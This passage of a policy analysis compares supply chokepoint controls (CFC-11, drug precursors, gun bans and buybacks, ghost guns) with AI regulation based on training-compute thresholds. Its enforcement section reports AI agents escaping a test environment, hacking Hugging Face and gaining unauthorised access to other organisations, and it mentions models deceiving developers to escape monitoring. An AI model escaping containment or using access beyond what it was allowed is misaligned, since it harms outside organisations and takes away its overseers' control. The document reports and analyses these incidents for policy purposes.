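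2. Stations in South Korea and Japan picked up plumes of the gas. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined these readings with models of how the wind carries pollution. They traced about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.
3. Investigators on the ground had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11 widely, as the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* recounts.

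*Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* in HVAC&R News reports that China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. Global emissions then fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019. The timing suggests that exposure and the Chinese crackdown worked, although the authorities had already closed some illegal plants before the 2019 study.

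Remote detection was slow and imprecise. Emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone announced the increase. The measurements identified two provinces rather than particular factories, and eastern China accounted for only about half of the global increase. Rigby told Eos that the signal becomes more diffuse as it travels from the source, and the monitoring network did not cover every region. Closer stations help, as the two sites in Zhejiang province used in *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* were more sensitive to emissions from the surrounding area than the South Korean station.

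CFC-11 was also a good target for control because the gas escapes, has no natural source and drifts across borders to places where foreign scientists can measure it. But only the Chinese government could close the factories.

### When a chokepoint control lasts

| Control | Where new supply came from | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Methaqualone powder, early 1980s | A few small laboratories | At least 20 years in the United States |
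| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Substitute ingredients and other distributors | 4 months for price, up to 18 for other effects |
| Retail sales of cold medicine, 2004–2006 | Mexican producers | Fewer laboratories, but no measurable effect on use |
| CFC production, worldwide from 2010 | Illegal production, partly in eastern China | About 3 years before CFC-11 emissions rose; emissions fell again after 2018 |

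Four cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, but they suggest six conditions for a lasting control:

1. Newcomers cannot learn to make the good quickly. It isn't enough that few firms make it now, as cocaine smuggling shows.
2. Offenders cannot use a different ingredient or a lawful product that contains the same one.
3. Every government with a producer or major distributor on its territory cooperates.
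4. Lawful users can do without the good, or are few enough for officials to follow each delivery. Industrial alcohol failed this test during Prohibition, because its few producers had too many customers to trace. The AI chip supply chain also has few producers and many lawful buyers.
5. Buyers have a substitute they will accept, so that demand shrinks while the control is in force.
6. Someone can detect a new producer and has the power to shut it down.

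Demand may be the most important of these factors in the long run. Smugglers brought in large amounts of CFCs in the 1990s, but their market was disappearing. Methamphetamine suppliers still had customers waiting, so they had a reason to keep looking until they found a way round each new law.

A control that meets only some of the conditions can still make a good scarce for a time. Eighteen months of scarcity kept people out of hospital in California, and a similar delay could help a government prepare for a new technology. It would be of little use if the rule were meant to stop anyone from having the good for decades.

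## Gun control: existing stock, refused registration and home manufacture

Closing a factory can make a drug scarce within weeks, because users consume what they have and soon need more. Guns last for decades, so stopping every sale would still leave the existing stock in private hands. *Underground Gun Markets*, by Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, puts that stock at 200 to 250 million guns in the United States in the mid-2000s. If owners lose, break or export 1% of a banned type each year, half of it will remain after 69 years. At 5% a year, the stock takes more than 13 years to halve.

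American states that ban a type of gun usually let existing owners keep their guns if they register them. In New York, according to CityLand, a registered owner may keep the gun for life but may not sell or leave it to another resident of the state. The stock should then shrink as owners die, if the state knows who they are.

### Registration in three states

Connecticut and New York tightened their bans on "assault weapons" in 2013, after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Illinois passed its ban in January 2023, six months after a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park. The term mostly covers semi-automatic rifles with military-style features such as a pistol grip. A semi-automatic gun fires one shot per trigger pull and reloads itself.

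| State and deadline | Guns registered | Estimated number owned | Share registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, end of 2013 | About 50,000 | 115,000 to 372,000 | 14–44% |
| New York, April 2014 | 44,485 | About 1 million | About 4% |
| Illinois, start of 2024 | 68,992 | No official estimate | Unknown |

The ownership estimates are much less reliable than the registration counts. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade group, produced both Connecticut figures (Haar 2014, *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*). For the higher one, it used national sales and manufacturing data to estimate that Connecticut residents owned 1.2 million rifles in 2011, of which 372,000 took high-capacity magazines. The new law covered nearly all of those 372,000.

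The foundation based its lower figure on 460,000 background checks on Connecticut rifle buyers between 1998 and 2013. About a quarter of rifles sold in those years were AR-15s, the best-known type of assault weapon, which gives an estimate of 115,000. The estimate leaves out private sales and other banned models but includes rifles that owners later sold or moved out of the state.

New York's figure of one million also comes from the foundation. Smith (2016), in *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act*, treats it as a number of guns, but The Trace (2015) treats it as a number of owners. If The Trace is right, the 23,847 people who registered were only 2.4% of those who should have.

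In Illinois, 29,357 people, or 1.2% of the state's licensed gun owners, had registered banned items by the deadline (The Center Square, *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*). Another 6,200 people registered in January 2024, after the deadline (WBEZ, 2024). The 1.2% is not a compliance rate, because many licence holders own no banned gun. One gun dealer told NPR Illinois that he would be amazed if the state had fewer than 10 million of these weapons (*Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered*, 2024), but he was guessing, and his figure would mean about four for every licence holder.

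Few of the people who ignored these laws faced charges. New York recorded 7,442 arrests and arraignments under its 2013 law by January 2016, but Campbell found that only 31 people had been charged with possessing an unregistered assault weapon and eight with failing to register. Most of the other cases involved handguns that were already illegal before the law. The sheriff of Ulster County told Smith that his deputies were "not actively out looking to enforce" the law, and 52 of the state's 62 counties passed resolutions against it.

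Connecticut has better court data. Kristen Miller's *Case Statistics for Firearms-Related Offenses (Dispositions), 2015-2025* (2026) lists the outcome of every charge over those eleven years. The courts disposed of 370 charges for first-time possession of an assault weapon that the owner had once held legally, and 52 of them ended in guilty verdicts or pleas. Prosecutors dropped many of the rest, sometimes in exchange for a guilty plea to something else. Even on the lowest ownership estimate, the 370 charges amount to about one a year for every 1,900 unregistered rifles.

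The Illinois State Police said in the first week of January 2024 that they would not pursue people who missed the registration deadline, WAKO News reported. Dozens of sheriffs had already refused to enforce the ban.

Owners who missed the deadline also had reason not to register late. One Illinois dealer told NPR Illinois that doing so amounts to "saying you have an illegal weapon". In a similar case, *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not punish someone for failing to register a gun if registering meant confessing to a crime. Congress responded by changing the federal law on machine guns and offering a short amnesty.

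Owners may also expect the courts to strike the bans down. A federal appeals court upheld the Illinois ban in July 2026 (Rich Miller, *Appeals court upholds Illinois assault weapons ban*, 2026). But the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the Connecticut and Cook County bans on 2 December and seemed closely divided (CBS News, *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans*, 2026). A ruling against those bans could also end the Illinois one (Seidel, *Assault weapons ban case could hinge on two 2nd Amendment rulings*).

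Low registration does not prove that the bans failed. Connecticut's top criminal justice official, Mike Lawlor, told Connecticut Public (2014) that the state had never aimed for a complete register and wanted fewer of these guns in circulation. A ban on sales can serve that goal without a complete register. But police cannot rely on an incomplete register to find out whether someone who becomes dangerous owns one of these guns, or where the guns go when an owner dies.

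### Buying the guns back

Australia, New Zealand and Canada told owners to give up banned guns and offered to pay for them.

| Country | Guns collected | Estimated number covered | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | About 640,000 | Very uncertain | Several states had no register of rifles |
| New Zealand, 2019 | About 60,000 | 55,000 to 240,000 | Police had registered only a minority of guns |
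| Canada, ban from 2020 | About 12,000 from businesses by spring 2025 | 150,000 to 518,000 | Government figure and industry figure |

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, Australia's states banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns. The federal government raised an income tax levy to pay owners roughly the market price for their guns. The buyback removed about a fifth of all guns in the country, but nobody knows what share of the banned guns it collected.

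Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill's *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (2010) compared Australian states where people handed in more guns with states where they handed in fewer. It estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, with no sign that people switched to other methods. The estimate for gun homicides was similar in size but much less precise. Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos were more sceptical in 2003, because gun deaths were already falling before 1996 and the types of gun surrendered had accounted for a small share of ordinary homicides. Since the buyback, Australians have bought so many permitted guns that the national total is above its 1996 level. After two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025, the government announced another buyback.

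New Zealand banned most semi-automatics within a month of the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019, in which 51 people died. Owners had until December to hand in the banned guns or have them permanently altered. They may have done so with as few as about a quarter of these guns or with nearly all of them, depending on which estimate of the stock is right. New Zealand later began to register all guns, which should make future estimates more accurate.

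Canada shows how hard it is to restart registration. In 2012 the government abolished its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns and destroyed most of the records. When it banned about 1,500 models in 2020, police had a list of owners for only some of those models. Ministers then repeatedly extended the amnesty that protected owners from prosecution. As of early 2026, it was due to end on 30 October that year. A trial buyback in Cape Breton in 2025 collected 25 guns, although officials had planned for about 200. Several provinces refused to help.

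All three governments offered money before they threatened prosecution. Australia's results look much better than those of the American registers, but Australia paid owners the value of the guns they gave up. American owners who register get only legal possession, and they tell the government where to come if it later decides to confiscate their guns. Public support for gun control was also much stronger in Australia.

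A buyback can reduce suicides even if many owners keep their guns. But to prevent massacres, it has to collect guns from the few owners who might commit one, and those owners may be the least likely to hand them in.

### Chicago's underground gun market

Cook and colleagues found that many illegal buyers in Chicago had trouble finding a gun, despite the large number in circulation. The city had banned most handguns since 1982, and almost no licensed dealers operated there. Over about fifteen months from 2001, the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh interviewed people in two poor South Side neighbourhoods with a homicide rate six times the national average. His interviewees included 265 young people, 147 other adults, 12 gun suppliers and 11 brokers who put buyers in touch with sellers.

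Young gun owners outside the gangs paid $250 to $400, usually for cheap pistols that sold legally for $50 to $100. Brokers charged $30 to $50 a sale, yet 30–40% of their attempted deals fell through. Sometimes the supplier had no gun, the two sides could not agree on where to meet, or the broker suspected the customer was a police officer. Of 17 regular thieves, only one said he could find a gun in less than a week.

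The researchers checked these accounts against interviews with arrestees in 22 cities in 1996 and 1997. In Chicago, 21% had ever owned a gun, compared with an average of 31% across the cities. Among Chicago arrestees who had never owned one but might want to, about 70% thought it would take at least a week to get one, compared with about 60% elsewhere, so Chicago was not a complete exception. However, the arrestees were not a representative sample of criminals, and answers from some cities, including Dallas, were implausible.

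Like drug dealers, gun sellers add a risk premium to their prices. But cocaine was easy to find on the same streets, so the danger of arrest alone doesn't explain the trouble buyers had. Cook and colleagues attribute it to a "thin" market, one with few buyers and sellers. They estimated its size in steps:

1. About 34 brokers each arranged 16 sales a year, or 544 in all.
2. Brokers handled up to 80% of the suppliers' sales, so the suppliers made about 680.
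3. Suppliers accounted for about half of all gun sales, which gives roughly 1,360 a year.

That is about one sale a year for every 30 residents. The same neighbourhoods had between 200,000 and a million cocaine sales a year.

A regular cocaine user buys again within days, so buyer and seller get to know each other, and a dealer who cheats loses future business. A gun buyer may not need another gun for years, so each sale is likely to be between strangers. With few customers, fewer people bother to sell, which makes guns harder to find and discourages more buyers. Illegal gun buyers lack both the websites, such as eBay, that can connect buyers and sellers in a small legal market and the known street corners where cocaine is sold.

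Drug gangs already knew most of the likely customers but mostly stayed out of gun dealing. One leader told Venkatesh it was not worth it because "not that many people" were buying. Gangs also feared the police, who tolerated much drug dealing but cracked down on a gang when they found a member with a gun. Chicago police confiscated more than 10,000 guns a year between 1999 and 2003, nearly as many as police in all of New York State. An earlier draft by Cook, Ludwig and colleagues (2005) also suggested that gangs restricted sales to protect their own monopoly on violence. The published version found little evidence that they tried hard to do so, and attributed their reluctance to deal in guns more to police pressure.

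The city's handgun ban deserves less credit. Cook and colleagues tracked gun ownership through the share of suicides involving a gun. After the ban, that share fell by 4.3 percentage points in Cook County, which is mostly Chicago, but by 8.8 points in neighbouring counties where the ban did not apply. Chicago had few gun owners before the law, which left fewer guns for thieves to steal and owners to resell.

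Many people could also get a gun without using the market. Of the young owners outside the gangs, 40% got their gun from a relative and only 6% from a broker. Other researchers have reported that criminals get guns easily. That may be true of people with the right family or friends, but the Chicago evidence shows that it was harder for everyone else.

AI chips last for years, as guns do, but a large developer buys thousands and later buys more. Illegal chip sellers could therefore have few customers and still develop the steady relationships with buyers that gun sellers lacked.

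### Machine guns: a small, registered stock

A machine gun keeps firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger. The National Firearms Act of 1934 kept machine guns legal but made owners register them and put a $200 tax on each transfer, about the price of a new Thompson submachine gun at the time. Buyers also had to give fingerprints and wait for federal approval. In 1986 Congress closed the register to new guns, so civilians can buy only those registered by May of that year. There are about 176,000 of them, and many sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

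Owners very rarely use registered machine guns in crime. The head of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told Congress in 1984 that these guns were not a law enforcement problem. The register did not close until 1986, so the freeze cannot explain why they were already so rarely used in crime. Registration, tax and vetting may have kept them away from criminals, but few civilians had wanted a machine gun before these rules existed, and people willing to complete the paperwork were probably unlikely to commit violent crime anyway.

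It also helped that Congress required machine guns to be registered when few civilians owned them, whereas Connecticut, New York and Illinois began registering assault weapons after decades of mass sales. Owners' incentives also differ. A registered machine gun is valuable because it is registered, and its owner would lose the gun and its resale value by breaking the law. An owner who registers an AR-15 in New York can no longer sell it within the state.

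Control of machine guns has recently weakened because criminals can make them out of other guns. A conversion device, often called a switch, is a small part that makes a semi-automatic pistol or rifle fire continuously. Federal law treats the device as a machine gun, but sellers have shipped large numbers from abroad and people can make them on 3D printers. Police recovered 658 devices in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023, according to the ATF. Connecticut courts disposed of seven charges in fiscal 2024 and 57 in fiscal 2025 for using a machine gun aggressively or giving one to a child, according to Kristen Miller's figures. Prosecutors dropped 52 of the 57. Her figures do not show how many of the charges involved conversion devices.

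The 1934 law applied to a small stock of complete weapons. A switch can convert an ordinary semi-automatic pistol into a machine gun, so the relevant stock also includes millions of pistols that nobody registered under that law.

### Kits and 3D printers

Federal law has long allowed people to make a gun for their own use without a licence or a serial number. This mattered little for most of the twentieth century, because few people had the tools or skill. Companies then began selling kits with a nearly finished frame, the part that the law treats as the gun. The sellers claimed that the kits were not firearms because the frame was unfinished. Buyers could skip the background check, and the completed weapons, which became known as ghost guns, had no serial number for police to trace.

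In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that counts a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun. The rule required sellers of those kits to have a licence, put a serial number on the frame and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The Court decided only that the rule was valid for at least some kits, so a company can still argue that the rule doesn't cover its product.

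| Year | Privately made guns that police sent for tracing |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 |
| 2021 | 19,273 |
| 2022 | 25,785 |
| 2023 | 27,490 |

The ATF's counts rose by 34% in 2022 and by 7% in 2023, the first full year of the rule. New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore reported declines, and Polymer80, the best-known kit maker, closed in 2024. The rule may have caused the slowdown, but violent crime was also falling, and the totals depend on how many guns police choose to send for tracing. Police also find guns years after they were built, so the counts would lag behind any fall in sales.

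In Connecticut, charges for making a gun without a serial number rose from one in fiscal 2022 to 52 in fiscal 2025, according to court figures. The state's ban dates only from 2019, and the increase may partly reflect police and prosecutors learning to use it. In 2024 an Illinois judge imposed prison terms of up to six years on a man who had sold ghost guns and a conversion device to an undercover investigator, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Obtains Prison Sentence in Case Against Suburban DuPage County* (2024).

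The kit rule depended on a fairly small number of companies that the ATF could inspect or sue. A 3D printer removes the need for them. In 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a crude plastic pistol that fired one shot at a time. Users downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department ordered the group to take them down. Copies stayed online while lawyers argued over whether publishing such files is protected speech. Later designs combine printed parts with ordinary metal ones and can fire repeatedly. Some are meant for countries where people cannot buy gun parts legally.

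Police still find few printed guns. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety collected figures from 20 American cities and counted just over 30 in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Printing a gun takes time and some skill, so it should appeal most where ordinary guns are scarce. Most American criminals have easier options, since thieves steal more than 500,000 guns a year. The numbers may therefore be low more because ordinary guns are easy to get than because controls on the design files have worked.

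A printed gun still needs ammunition, which is harder to make at home. One young Chicagoan paid $50 for ten bullets when the same money bought 500 legally, and others waited up to four weeks for theirs. Cook and colleagues also cite interviews with prisoners in England, who had found ammunition harder to get than guns. Controlling ammunition cannot disarm people who only want to show a gun, as many of the young Chicagoans did, and someone planning a single killing needs very little of it. But ammunition is a physical good that a government can still control after a gun's design has become public.

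## Duties triggered by training compute

The European Union, California and New York each place duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set number of computing operations. Few companies can pay for that much training, so regulators can easily find them, whereas Connecticut did not know who the owners were when it told them to register their rifles. Regulators have had more trouble learning what goes on inside those companies.

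### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate its training compute before a run begins:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (roughly the same thing as weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a quarter of the 10²⁶ that California and New York use.

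The formula works well on published cases. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta reported.

Outsiders can roughly check a training run's compute from the hardware. An H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 69 days to train the 200-billion-parameter model, so a run of that size would appear in a cloud company's rental records. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". This is truer of chips than of training runs, because developers and regulators can disagree about which operations count.

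### Three laws

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | As in California |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
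| Regulator | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; duties begin in January 2027 |

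A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may try to rebut the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but it kept the duties on the largest models in place. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

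In the United States, Congress could override the state laws. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law, and AI companies have long complained about this patchwork of state rules. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws. Neither had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to remain after the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, but thinks a federal standard could follow.

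### Telling the public and being safe

SB 53 requires each developer to write its own safety framework and lets the state fine developers that don't follow theirs. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a developer that promises more takes on more legal risk. If two companies each test a model for a week, only the one that promised a month of testing breaks the law. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

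New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The Senate draft of September 2026 would revive the idea nationally. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government stop a release, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

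The EU's AI Act already imposes a duty to be safe, at least on paper, since developers must reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. But the Act does not define how much reduction is enough. Technical standards could define it, and a company that followed them would be legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Instead, the Commission points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not carry the same presumption.

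The Code's rules on who is responsible for risk are much easier to check than its demand for a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and must give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power. An inspector can ask for their names and budgets. Assigning responsibility is also the kind of measure that worked best in Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's study of American workplaces.

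### What the fines deter

Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue promises in its framework to test each new model for a month, then skips the testing and makes an extra $100 million by releasing early. These numbers are invented but modest for a leading developer.

Under SB 53, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. In Becker's formula, the expected gain from an offense is Y − *pf*, where Y is the gain, *p* is the probability of being punished and *f* is the fine. A company that gained $100 million from a violation would still be $99 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The attorney general would have to prove a hundred separate violations to cancel the gain. New York's higher fine of $3 million would make little difference.

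The EU could fine the same company up to $900 million. A detection rate of just over 11% would then make the breach unprofitable. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of it, the fine would be $90 million and the breach would be profitable even if detection were certain.

California's fine makes more sense as a penalty for not filing a document. If preparing a report costs $500,000, a 50% chance of a $1 million fine is enough to make filing worthwhile. The same fine would be far too small for a law that required companies to delay a profitable release.

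Companies also fear things that the formula leaves out, such as lawsuits and the loss of customers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can go beyond fines by evaluating a model itself and restricting access to it. Losing the European market could cost a large developer more than the fine, although European businesses that depend on the model would suffer too.

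### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also evaluate the model, demand specific changes and, as a last resort, fine the company for breaking the rules. This range of escalating measures resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

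Developers have complied unevenly with even the simple duty to publish a summary of their training data. Euractiv found that many had given few details or none. The Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

The harder test concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that they had already volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late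 November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. The Commission had not announced a fine.

The Commission may not have the power to punish the escapes. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the lawyers Constantin cites say this exemption covers the tests. If they are right, the duties triggered by training compute start too late to cover accidents during development. The Commission may still be able to act against the same company over its released models.

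California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from this use. But its definition of a critical incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may meet neither condition.

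When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on much older and broader laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances. The complaint alleges that:

- hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it
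- OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies
- OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing
- OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) likewise describes a case about deceptive safety claims and danger to the public.

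The unfair competition law has a maximum penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but Californian courts have counted a separate violation for each person a company misled. On that basis, the maximum penalty for misleading 400 people would equal the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, and OpenAI has millions of users. A judge can also order the company to change how it tests models. The unfair competition law has no compute threshold, so the state does not have to prove how many operations OpenAI used to train a model.

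The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using general consumer protection law. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

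Both cases make disclosure duties look more useful than one would expect from their small fines. If a company has to publish what it does to keep its models under control, prosecutors can compare the statement with what happened and sue for deception if the two don't match. But prosecutors usually start looking only after an incident, and judging by California's complaint, even a subpoena may not get them the facts quickly.

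The EU has few people to look for problems before an incident. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on the developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results.

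### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold would soon lose its meaning, even with perfect verification. The slowest rate of improvement that *The Closing Window* collects is threefold a year. Even at that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (3²·¹ ≈ 10). An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2026, enough to trigger California's law, would take only 10²⁵ by early 2028.

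Compute also tracks ability less closely than it did when lawmakers chose the thresholds. Epoch AI, which estimates the training compute of major models, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 was the better model despite using less compute. OpenAI had shifted effort from the initial training on text to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software reinforces what worked. SB 53 and the EU's rules both count this later training. But a developer may run it in many rounds over months, so the total can cross a threshold well after the first version of the model exists.

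Distillation is harder to deal with. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested two ways of improving a model with 32 billion parameters. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought its score on a difficult mathematics competition to 47%. Fine-tuning it instead on examples that the larger, stronger R1 model had helped to produce brought the score to 72.6% and needed far less computing. The smaller model benefited from compute already spent on R1, which the formula for the smaller model's own training does not include.

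The EU counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but this closes only part of the gap. Suppose a developer has a 200-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens. At about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on these and nine trillion other tokens takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The total is 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the EU threshold, even if training the original model took 10²⁶. New York's 2025 bill applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have covered some models that a simple compute threshold misses.

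Finally, a model can become more capable after training if its user lets it work longer on each problem. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 200-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a thousand-token answer. If it first writes 99,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses a hundred times as much. The extra computation can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but *Beyond Training* found that no existing regime attaches a duty to it.

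A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If developers offered them all in Europe, the AI Office's evaluation unit would have about three to nine models for each of its 36 staff. Many of these models would be much less capable than the leading ones by then. Raising the threshold would cut the workload, but it would also exempt smaller models that may have dangerous abilities. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, whereas changing California's requires the legislature to act.

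### Disputed totals and developers near the line

Developers can reach very different totals for a model's training compute depending on which parameters they count. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The lower figure is correct because the computers never performed the other operations, but a regulator that knew only the model's total size would calculate the higher one.

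How to count compute is less clear when a developer reuses what a failed run produced or merges parts of several models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 0.9 × 10²⁵ in good faith after using nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Businesses sometimes stay small to avoid regulation. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees, and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. AI developers could similarly keep their training compute below a legal threshold, but there is no good public evidence that they do. Leading companies no longer publish their totals, and outside estimates are too rough to distinguish 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from 1.1 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3 was well below the EU threshold, but DeepSeek's limited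 access to chips and strong incentive to save money could also explain that.

The incentive to stay below the threshold probably differs between companies. A leading company would lose too much by shrinking a training run to avoid some paperwork. Meta announced a model trained with nearly four times the EU threshold in the same month that the EU published the Act. A smaller developer that could reach 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations might well stop at 0.9 × 10²⁵. Its model would be almost as capable, and the main loss would be that the regulator learned less about it. Heavier duties would make stopping short more attractive, and a ban on training above the threshold would make it the only lawful choice.

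### Perplexity as an alternative

In late November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

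To measure it, an evaluator shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens, the perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the product of the probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

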